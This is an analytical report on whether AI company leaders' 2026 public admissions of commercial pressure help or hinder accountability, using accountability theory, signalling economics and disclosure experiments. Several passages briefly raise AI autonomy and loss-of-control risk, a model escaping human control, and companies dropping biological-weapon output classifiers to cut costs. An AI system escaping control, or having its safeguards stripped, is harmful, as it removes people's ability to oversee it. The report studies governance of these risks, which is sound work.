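# Do AI insiders' public admissions of bad incentives increase or reduce accountability?

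## What AI insiders have said, and what accountability requires

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, capital and a technical lead, and during 2026 some of their founders and leaders said publicly that this competition can pull them away from doing right. In this report, an *admission* is a public statement by an insider (a founder, an executive, or a current or former employee) that their own organisation faces incentives that can conflict with doing right. People disagree about the effects of admissions, which may help outsiders hold the companies to account but may also soften criticism and win the companies trust that their conduct has not earned. Researchers have studied similar questions among doctors, financial advisers and firms that publicise their good works, and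 their findings provide some evidence relevant to AI.

### The Vatican address

One of the plainest admissions came from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model. He spoke on 25 May 2026 at the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) said that every frontier lab (a company that trains the most advanced models), "including Anthropic", works under incentives and constraints that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and the "older, plainer pressures of pride and ...". He said that even people who mean well "will always be influenced by those incentives".

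He therefore asked people outside these incentives to pay close attention and say hard things, and he closed by asking for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He mentioned governments once, in a list with religious communities, civil society and scholars, and asked all of them to take AI seriously, look closely and "push events in a better direction". He proposed no regulator, no auditor, and no duty on Anthropic to answer the critics he invited. His questions to the Church concerned the global poor, human flourishing and the nature of AI models, not who should govern the labs.

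It would be unfair to expect draft legislation from a short speech at a church event, and Anthropic has backed specific laws elsewhere. But Olah spoke with the company's support. Anthropic posted the text as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* and described the appearance as part of its own initiative to widen the conversation about AI. (In the company's slightly different version, the hoped-for critics also "insist on safety".) When he spoke, Anthropic was in talks to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, and the Pentagon had dropped the company from its top classified AI work in April over Anthropic's restrictions on use, according to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*. His argument for outside oversight could help the company in its dispute with the Pentagon and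 still be correct.

### Statements from other leaders

Four months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been blunter about the companies themselves. On 26 January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI, which included a list of actors who might use it to seize power. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and granted that this was awkward for a chief executive to say. He argued that the companies control large data centres, train the models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could "brainwash". He concluded that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it curious that Amodei listed AI companies only fourth, behind the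 Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI, and other autocracies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the pressures on AI companies in more detail than Olah later would. He wrote that the intensity of the commercial race will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risk that AI systems act against their makers' intentions. He thought legislation was the only solution. He gave the example of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that detect and block output that could help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, these account for close to 5% of the total cost of running the model, and they cut into Anthropic's margins. Some rivals have no such classifiers, and nothing obliges a company to keep the ones it has. Amodei feared that companies would remove them to save money.

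By June 2026 Amodei had published a more demanding proposal online, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that transparency rules were no longer enough and asked for a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Olah, who also works at Anthropic, describes much the same pressures, but his speech proposes no institution with power over the company.

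Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was running it at the time, described the same bind in a conversation at Stanford published on 18 June (McDowell, 2026). (By August he had moved to a chairman's role, as Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported.) He called the present climate probably "the most ferocious competitive environment" there has ever been, and "pretty life or death" for the companies. "We're in a prisoners' dilemma", he said. In a prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Here cooperation means taking longer to make a model safe before releasing it, and Hassabis said "a defector has some advantage".

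He wanted "some form of government involvement", as long as it was light, quick to adapt and probably informed by the leading labs. The last condition would let the companies help design their own supervision. Hassabis later proposed a standards body. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reply appears in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, welcomed Hassabis's description of the race as "extremely intense" but was disappointed by the remedy. Hassabis had sounded more relaxed at Davos earlier in the year. When a reporter asked whether he felt pressed to make money through things like advertising, he replied that "we don't feel any immediate pressure" to make knee-jerk decisions, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, since one was about revenue and the other about safety and release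 dates, but they give rather different pictures of the company.

The nearest equivalent from OpenAI is a blog post that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in April 2026 after somebody reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house. He wrote that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", and PC Gamer took its headline, *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, from that line. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* explained the image as meaning that people who have seen artificial general intelligence coming cannot stop trying to control it. Altman proposed spreading the technology widely so that no one has the ring, and said that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" and "not to have all the power". He also apologised in the post, and TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quoted him as not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict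 with our previous board", which had caused "a huge mess for the company". Altman (2026) returned to the choice between concentrated and widely shared power in *Our principles* on 26 April.

### Who speaks, and about what

Olah, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all spoke while they held leadership positions at their companies. Leaders' admissions are worth more to outsiders because leaders can change what the company does next, but they also have the most reason to choose their words with the company's interests in mind. Zvi thought Amodei was "severely limited" in what he could say out loud, and perhaps in what he allowed himself to think.

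Employees are usually closer to particular decisions and have less protection if they talk about them. In 2026, Google DeepMind staff openly fought the company over defence contracts, and three current employees and a former one described the tensions inside the lab to Fortune. People who have left can speak more freely, though they lose access and influence. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that the labs were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh (2026) discussed his case as a choice between what the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice". Umoh added that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are dissenting on principle or seeking absolution after the fact.

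The content of a statement matters more here than the speaker's rank. Olah and Hassabis described a general incentive that affects everything a lab does. In his passage on classifiers, Amodei discussed a specific decision, whether to keep paying for a safeguard, and the incentive not to. Coxon's talk of superintelligence is mainly about a danger of the technology. So is Altman's acknowledgement, in a September interview that Umoh described, that AI could escape human control.

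Statements about a general incentive or a specific decision count as admissions because they concern the company's reasons for acting, which are what outsiders have to judge. Warnings about the technology do not count. An executive can say that AI may kill millions of people without implying anything about whether the executive's company is behaving well. Such a warning can even flatter the company by presenting its product as enormously powerful and the company as responsible enough to handle it.

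Some statements are borderline. Amodei's sentence about a "tier of risk" refers to what AI companies are able to do, and counts as an admission of bad incentives only when read with his passages on the race and the cost of safeguards. In his apology about the board, Altman admitted a particular wrong. The apology would count if he had connected the episode with something OpenAI stood to gain.

A *conflict of interest* is a clash between what someone owes to others and what benefits them personally or commercially. *Disclosure* means telling the people affected about such a conflict, either because a rule requires it (mandatory disclosure) or by choice (voluntary disclosure). Olah's address was a voluntary disclosure, but an unusually general one. A doctor who tells a patient about a payment from a drug company names the payer and is discussing a specific treatment, whereas Olah named no payment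 or decision and was addressing more or less everybody. Findings about doctors and patients should therefore be applied to AI companies with some care.

### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, people call a company accountable when it seems open and willing to take criticism. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls this kind of accountability a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or organisation. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call them to account. Candour is evidence of the virtue, but a company can be candid even when nobody can call it to account.

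Accountability as a mechanism is the stricter idea. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an *actor*, which is a person or an organisation, and a *forum*, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

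Scholars have disputed whether that last element belongs in the definition. Bovens kept it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions separates the "non-committal provision of information" from "being held to account". A forum need not punish anyone in a given case. He chose the word "consequences" to include informal ones, such as ruinous publicity, and to cover forums like ombudsmen, who often cannot impose a penalty themselves but can prompt other bodies to act.

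This definition excludes several things that resemble accountability. A monologue does not qualify because nobody can question the speaker, and neither does an account that the actor is free to withhold. Transparency gives a forum information but does not guarantee that a forum will examine it. Consultation is also excluded, because being consulted before a decision gives people no power to judge it afterwards. Much of what Olah asked for at the Vatican ("dialogue and mutual effort", a "long collaboration") is consultation in Bovens's sense, which may improve what Anthropic does but does not make Anthropic answerable for it.

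Bovens also classed forums as political, legal, administrative, professional or social. Olah's critics would form a social forum, the type that includes interest groups, charities, churches and the wider public. Bovens was doubtful about social forums because they often can't pass judgement or impose sanctions, and because it can be unclear who the forum is. The regulator that Amodei proposed would be an administrative forum with formal power to stop a release.

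Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and AI companies are private. Ideas about the accountability of public bodies are often applied to private ones, and *The accountability of non‐governmental actors in the digital sphere* sets out a framework for private actors in the digital world. The difference still matters because a minister owes parliament an explanation as part of the job, while a private company owes one only where a law, a contract or its own charter creates the duty.

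### A short test

Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, so an admission, which is only a statement, cannot amount to accountability by itself. At most, it can help the forum hold the actor to account, and Bovens's definition suggests three questions about where it might help.

- **New information.** Does a forum learn something about the company's conduct that it did not know before?
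- **A reason to ask.** Does the forum gain grounds for a question that the company would find hard to brush aside?
- **Power to act.** Can the forum impose a consequence that it could not impose before, or has the company bound itself to accept one?

Most of the statements above do well on only one of these.

| Statement | New information | A reason to ask | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, May 2026 | Little; he named types of pressure and no decisions | Yes: which decisions did the pressures change? | None |
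| Amodei, January 2026 | Some; he put a figure on the cost of a safeguard | Yes: who would know if a company switched its classifiers off? | None directly; he called for legislation |
| Amodei, online by June 2026 | Little about Anthropic's own conduct | Yes: will Anthropic support a bill that contains these powers? | Only if a legislature enacts the proposal |
| Hassabis, published June 2026 | Some; he confirmed that lab leaders discuss safety with one another | Yes: has Google DeepMind ever cut testing short to keep up? | None |
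| Altman, April 2026 | Little | Weak; he described the whole field and its temptations | None |

The middle column is easy to fill in because a general admission invites an obvious follow-up question. Whether anyone asks it, and whether the company has to reply, depends on the forum. A journalist can ask Hassabis, but he can decline to answer. A legislative committee that can summon witnesses is in a stronger position, so the same admission can be useful in one country but have little effect in another.

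The power to act is the hardest requirement to meet with words alone, and arguably the most important. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who counted building the capabilities to penalize misconduct as part of accountability itself. On that view, an insider who admits the problem and then helps build the missing regulator contributes far more than one who only admits it.

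### Two hypotheses

The hopeful hypothesis is that admissions strengthen accountability. An outside critic who alleges that commercial pressure distorts safety decisions can normally expect a denial or a demand for proof. After Olah's speech, Anthropic can hardly deny the pressure, so the argument can turn to how the company handles it. A legislator can cite Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma when an industry lobbyist promises self-regulation. Others can use these admissions even if the speakers were insincere. Admissions can also help before a forum has its full powers. Amodei described the public concern that follows from candour about risk as "democratic accountability working as it should". That goes too far by Bovens's definition, because a worried public cannot question Anthropic or block a model. But worried voters can press legislators to create such powers, and an insider's admission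 makes it harder for opponents to dismiss their worry as ignorant. If this hypothesis is right, admissions should lead to sharper questions from forums, new legal powers, and changes in company decisions.

The rival hypothesis is that admissions weaken accountability, and its most plausible version doesn't require a cynical speaker either. People who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel they have done their duty, and may then resist temptation less. Listeners may trust a candid company more and demand less from it. Critics who accept an invitation to be "earnest, thoughtful" partners may find it awkward to turn hostile. An admission about "every frontier AI lab" also spreads the fault so widely that no one has to answer for it. Bovens described a version of this within a single organisation as the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot work out who contributed what.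 In this case, responsibility is spread across several companies.

Self-interest would make these effects worse. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) regarded the January essay as partly a marketing message, from a company whose focus on safety had helped it win business customers. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the public may be detecting "some ulterior motives behind some of that messaging", such as raising money. If the weakening hypothesis is right, admissions should make the public like the companies more and demand binding rules less, while the companies admit the general problem but fight specific constraints. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, an article on the April blog post, criticized OpenAI for the last of these, saying that Altman had spent a decade sounding the alarm about AI and was now using the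 company's resources to fight efforts to put it under democratic oversight.

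## What an admission tells outsiders, and whether sincerity matters

Both hypotheses depend on what listeners can reasonably conclude from an admission. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the general question of how far a listener should believe a better-informed speaker who has a stake in what the listener does next. The answer depends largely on how much a dishonest speaker would lose by saying the same thing.

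### Talk that costs nothing

A statement is *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows something a receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender is free to lie, and the receiver knows this.

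Cheap talk can still be informative if the two parties' interests are close enough. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* describe the extremes. The sender can reveal everything, and the receiver can believe it, if both want the same thing. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the messages are worthless, and economists call the result "babbling".

Crawford and Sobel showed that between the extremes, the sender gives only a coarse report. Suppose that a lab's safety practices deserve a score between 0 and 1, and that outsiders think every score equally likely. The public wants to trust the lab exactly as much as it deserves, but the lab wants 0.1 more trust than that. The lab cannot credibly announce an exact score, because the public knows that a lab at 0.5 would be tempted to announce 0.6.

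The lab can convey at most whether its score is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. A lab exactly on the line would like a trust level of 0.4. If it says "low", the public assumes 0.15, the middle of the low range, and if it says "high", the public assumes 0.65, the middle of the high range. Both are 0.25 away from the level the lab wants, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Labs below the line do better with "low" and labs above it do better with "high", which is why the public can believe them. If the lab wants 0.25 or more of undeserved trust, the public can't learn anything from either word.

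Olah's general remark about incentives is a coarse report of this kind. Its vagueness limits how much a listener should infer from it, but doesn't prove bad faith, because in the model listeners shouldn't believe a more precise claim even from a truthful lab.

### Making a false statement expensive

Most speakers lose something by lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added this loss to the Sobel and Crawford model. The loss grows with the size of the lie, and a number, *k*, sets its weight. He suggested that the loss might come from sources such as random audits backed by penalties, the work of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying.

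When *k* is zero, the model is cheap talk again. When *k* is very large, speakers come close to telling the truth. At values in between, almost every speaker exaggerates and listeners discount what they hear. A speaker who told the exact truth would then do badly, because listeners would discount that too. This is unfair to an honest lab, but outsiders can raise *k* for everybody through audits with penalties.

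A *costly signal* is an act or statement that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI with a slightly different definition, under which the sender must suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to do what it said. CSET distinguishes four kinds of signal. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink money at the start, for instance into testing facilities. It can take on later costs, such as those of continuing to verify its systems. Or it can make an investment that it may partly recover, such as research into more interpretable models.

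Olah did not commit Anthropic to anything of this sort in his address, although the interpretability research he leads is an example of the last kind. The classifiers Amodei described come closer, because Anthropic pays for them every time it runs certain models.

Individuals can send costly signals too. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Someone only pretending to worry would probably have signed. His refusal is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that his estimate of the danger (about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone) is correct.

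### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that an outsider starts with even odds on whether a company is trustworthy or strategic, where a strategic company is one that says whatever helps it. Trustworthy companies make an admission with probability 0.6 and strategic companies with probability 0.5. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 60 trustworthy ones and 50 strategic ones will make the admission. An outsider who hears it is therefore listening to a trustworthy company in 60 cases out of 110:

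P(trustworthy | admission) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

Belief has risen only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55. Now suppose the admission has a drawback for the company, such as having to open its records to an auditor, and only 10 of the 100 strategic companies are willing to make it. The same calculation gives 60 cases out of 70, or about 0.86.

| Trustworthy companies admit | Strategic companies admit | Belief after an admission | Belief after silence |
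|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The third row shows that an admission isn't always more informative when it does the company more harm. Here the harm is so great that it deters trustworthy companies as well, and the listener learns no more than from an admission that does little harm. How much the listener learns depends on the ratio between the first two columns. In the last row, strategic companies have noticed that candour wins customers and make admissions more readily than trustworthy ones, so an admission should lower the listener's opinion of the company.

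It is hard to say which row describes AI companies in 2026. Leaders of rival labs described much the same pressures within a few months of one another, with little visible harm to any of them. This suggests that the two probabilities are close together. An outsider who hears the same general admission from several labs shouldn't add up the small increases, since the later speakers may have copied the earlier ones.

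### "Every lab, including ours"

An admission can reveal something about the pressure itself as well as the speaker's character. Olah has worked inside a frontier lab and most of his listeners haven't, so his statement that commercial pressure affects well-meaning people is some evidence that it does. But he said every frontier lab faces this pressure, which makes his statement almost useless for comparing labs.

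Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that lab A has cut a safety test short and a 40% chance that lab B has. A co-founder of lab A then says that every lab, including A, is under pressure to do such things. The outsider might reasonably raise the estimates to 30% and 50%. Lab B would still seem 20 points more likely than lab A to have cut a test short, for the same reasons as before.

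A legislator deciding whether all labs need a rule can use this information, but a customer choosing a supplier or an engineer choosing an employer can't do much with it. The wording also protects the speaker, because an admission that implicates every competitor doesn't put lab A at a disadvantage to lab B. If lab A instead said, "We shortened the testing of this model by three weeks because a rival was about to launch," lab B could use that sentence against it, and a journalist could ask for the dates.

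### What silence about the details suggests

Olah's general admission left out the details. According to a well-known argument, listeners should read such silence as bad news. Kartik explains that in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a speaker who can withhold information but cannot lie. In cheap talk the speaker can lie freely, so this is the opposite case, and it can produce the opposite result.

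Suppose inspectors give every lab a safety score from 1 to 10, and each lab may publish its score or stay silent. At first the public assumes that a silent lab is average, at 5.5, so every lab with a 6 or better gains by publishing. That leaves only labs with scores of 1 to 5 among the silent, so the public lowers its guess to 3, and the labs with a 4 or a 5 now publish too. The guess falls to 2, then to 1.5, and another lab publishes each time. In the end only the lab with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and the public can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

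The argument depends on strong conditions: the public must know that the scores exist, publishing them must be cheap, and readers must be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last condition with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold information. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. Senders predicted receivers' actions fairly accurately, and their predictions were correlated with how much they withheld.

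People with nothing to hide may also stay silent. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that a speaker who doesn't know what the audience wants to hear may do best to say nothing. They mention a finding that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings don't post them. Relatively good restaurants do post theirs, to distinguish themselves from worse ones.

AI companies have legitimate reasons, such as security and commercial confidentiality, to withhold details of their release decisions. They also usually have no independently verified score to publish. So for now, outsiders should count a lab's silence about those details only slightly against it. If independent assessors had regular access to labs' records, a lab that had resisted bad incentives could prove it, and other labs' silence would be much harder to excuse.

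### The same company, writing to investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, which companies must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. American securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements and omissions in such a filing, so *k* is far higher here than for a speech. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section is 69,800 words long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Meta's at 15,600.

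When a company can be punished for leaving a risk out, trustworthy and strategic companies alike will include everything. The length of a risk disclosure is therefore not a measure of candour, and a warning that both kinds of company would print doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The law is also meant to protect investors in particular. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic wrote little there about the risks to everyone else.

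The filing is more useful on particular points. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reports that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

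That last statement is a sharper admission than Olah's because it gives a competitive reason for a specific and risky course of action. A company raising money has a motive to make its plans sound bold. But where the filing and the speeches differ in tone, outsiders have some reason to trust the filing more, since investors can sue over it.

### The dispute over motive

Commentators on AI have mostly argued about whether the leaders mean what they say. Alexander's essay of 15 October 2026 defends their sincerity at length against the charge that their warnings are a plot to make the product sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win rules that only large companies could meet.

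He argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Hinton is an imperfect example because he worked at Google until 2023, but he left to give his warnings.

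Alexander's other main argument is that Amodei voiced his worries about AI eight years before he had a company to market, so they are unlikely to have begun as marketing. A record of a debate on 27 October 2013 shows Amodei discussing the risk that superintelligence destroys humanity, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast interview, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was already worried about an arms race in which companies neglect safety.

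The case for a commercial or political motive rests on what the companies stood to gain in the autumn of 2026. An Associated Press report of 27 September, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), connected the latest warnings with the approaching midterm elections and the stock market listings that both companies were preparing. The experts and former government evaluators interviewed for the report thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

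Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of existential risk is more comfortable for Silicon Valley. She said it draws attention away from environmental damage, hacking incidents, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war, where "these systems are already used to kill people". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. An OpenAI spokesperson noted that the company had recently paused training its most advanced models. Such a pause costs the company money, which publishing an essay does not.

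David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, also attacked the warnings, dismissing calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and Shoker agree on little beyond their suspicion, since Shoker wants more attention to the harms of AI and Sacks wants people to stop using them as an argument for slowing it down. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, writes that industry insiders with their own reasons to oppose regulation have been promoting the story of a plot, but grants that well-funded groups are pushing the opposite message too. Treating a financial interest as enough to discredit a speaker would rule out most people on both sides.

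On this evidence, Alexander is right that the leaders believe the technology is dangerous. He explains much less about why they chose a particular month to say so or why they favour one remedy over another, which is what the Associated Press was asking about. A person can hold a belief for 13 years and still pick the most profitable moment to repeat it. Kahn, who saw marketing in Amodei's January essay, was careful not to call it insincere.

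A bigger gap in the dispute is that nearly all of it concerns warnings about the technology rather than incentives. A leader can be sincere about extinction while staying vague about which decisions money has shaped. Amodei's words in 2013 cannot show how Anthropic, founded in 2021, behaves under pressure. The most telling evidence about incentives in Alexander's essay is a story from *The New Yorker*. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, showed executives a plan for averting an arms race by building a coalition of labs. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, kept coming back to "How do we raise more money? How do we win?" This account identifies a person, a proposal and a reaction, and it reached the public through a former employee and two reporters.

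Sincerity also doesn't guarantee better conduct. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe their warnings but denies that their sincerity is a reason for anyone else to believe them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares two plans for American AI companies. One is openly domineering. In the other, which Alexander wants to keep possible, the well-meaning companies race ahead and use their lead to do safety work before anyone less careful catches up. Buterin finds the second far more thoughtful in tone but "basically the exact same thing" in practice. In his view, a sincere fear of worse rivals can be a reason to go faster.

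### If companies only maximise profit

Some people who worry about AI safety would treat every AI company as a profit-maximiser, whatever its leaders' motives. They argue that only investors and large technology companies can supply the money and computing power needed to stay at the frontier, and that these backers expect a return. On this view, a lab that gave up profit for safety would lose its backers to a less scrupulous rival, so the labs that remain at the frontier are the ones that behave like ordinary businesses. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and within days he was chief executive again.

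Anthropic's filing partly supports this argument and partly weakens it. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can't honour without enormous revenue. But he also finds that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Investors who can't remove the founders have less power over them than the argument assumes, at least until the company needs more money. The leaders' intentions could therefore matter, though it's unclear how much.

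Suppose the argument is right anyway. Then outsiders shouldn't relax a rule because a chief executive seems thoughtful, but candour can still be useful. Amodei's figure for the cost of classifiers would help anyone drafting a rule about them, and an auditor could check it whatever his reasons for giving it.

A profit-maximising company will also sometimes want what the public wants. If it already pays for a safeguard, it gains when the law makes its rivals pay too. When interests overlap like this, even a statement that commits the company to nothing can be informative. But the same company would also welcome a rule too expensive for small competitors to follow, so outsiders have to examine the particular rule it proposes.

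Profit-maximisers also respond to penalties, perhaps more reliably than idealists do. The speakers in Kartik's model exaggerate less when lying hurts them more, and they don't need good intentions to do so. A legislator who takes the most cynical view of AI companies therefore has a strong reason to demand specific statements that an auditor can check, and to fine the companies when those statements are false.

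## How disclosing a conflict changes the discloser's conduct

AI lab leaders who admit to bad incentives are mostly telling the truth, but even a sincere admission could make their later conduct worse. Under the weakening hypothesis, people who have been open about a conflict of interest may feel freer to act on it. Researchers have tested this mainly in laboratory experiments where one person advises a stranger and can earn money by misleading them.

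### The coin jars and the houses

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported an experiment with jars of coins, and much of the later research responds to it. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The researchers divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators. An adviser examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value.

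Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For about half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed the adviser's incentive to the estimator.

The researchers also paid every adviser for an honest private estimate of each jar. The gap between this estimate and the advice shows how much the adviser exaggerated.

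| Adviser's situation | Private estimate | Advice given | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $15.62 | $16.48 | $0.82 |
| Conflict, hidden | $16.79 | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $7.10 |

(The last column differs slightly from a simple subtraction because some entries were missing.) Disclosure more than doubled the inflation. Estimators made some allowance for the warning, but not enough. The result compares only 22 advisers with a hidden conflict and 21 with a disclosed one, and the researchers excluded two suggestions, $0.01 and $4,000, from one adviser. The use of coins is another weakness, because people tend to undervalue a jar of them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice.

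*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) used house prices instead. In the version that Cain describes, 261 people took part and each adviser kept the same estimator for four rounds. Only advisers saw the tax assessments and the prices of comparable homes. Under disclosure, they had to copy out by hand a sentence telling the estimator how they were paid. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices $31,351 above their private estimates, and advisers who disclosed the conflict suggested prices $51,562 above theirs. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000.

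Disclosure did not significantly change the advice of advisers without a conflict, so writing out a disclosure wasn't enough by itself to distort advice. From the third round on, everyone learned the actual price of the previous house, but this didn't appear to reduce the effect. A later direct replication also found that disclosure made advisers more biased. It found little effect on what advisees did, although when the original study and the replication were combined, advisees ended up with less money under disclosure. The finding about advisers is therefore fairly solid, at least for people in this kind of game.

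### Why disclosure made the advice worse

Cain and his co-authors offered two explanations. One is *moral licensing*, the tendency to feel freer to act badly after having acted well. An adviser with a hidden conflict holds back a little out of concern for the person being advised. Once the adviser has warned that person, giving biased advice seems fairer.

Even an adviser with no conscience could engage in *strategic exaggeration*. Suppose an adviser wants the estimator to guess $22. If the adviser expects the estimator to believe everything, the best advice is $22. If a disclosure will lead the estimator to subtract $4, the best advice is $26, which makes up for the discount.

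In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) admit that strategic exaggeration is a little puzzling. If more bias brings more money, an adviser with no scruples should exaggerate as much as possible even without disclosure. (The coin-jar bonus stopped growing once the guess was $5 too high, so advisers there had some reason to aim at a particular figure.) They also summarise two follow-up studies from the 2011 article. In the study of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased, apparently because they thought a suspicious listener would ignore anything extreme. In the study of licensing, people who were asked for ethical judgements thought it less unethical to mislead somebody on purpose if a disclosure came first.

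That is good evidence that people find the excuse persuasive, but it doesn't show how much of the extra $20,000 on a house came from the excuse and how much from calculation.

In an AI company, strategic exaggeration would affect only what people say. A lab that expects the public to discount its assurances might make bolder claims about the safety of its models. Licensing could affect any decision, including how long to test a model before release, and it works on people who care about doing right. So if Amodei and Olah are as sincere as their defenders believe, their sincerity counts against the charge of cynical calculation but makes licensing more of a concern.

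### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflicts, but in real life people often can. A doctor, for example, can decline to see a drug company's sales representative. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran three experiments to test whether being able to avoid a conflict changes the effect of disclosure.

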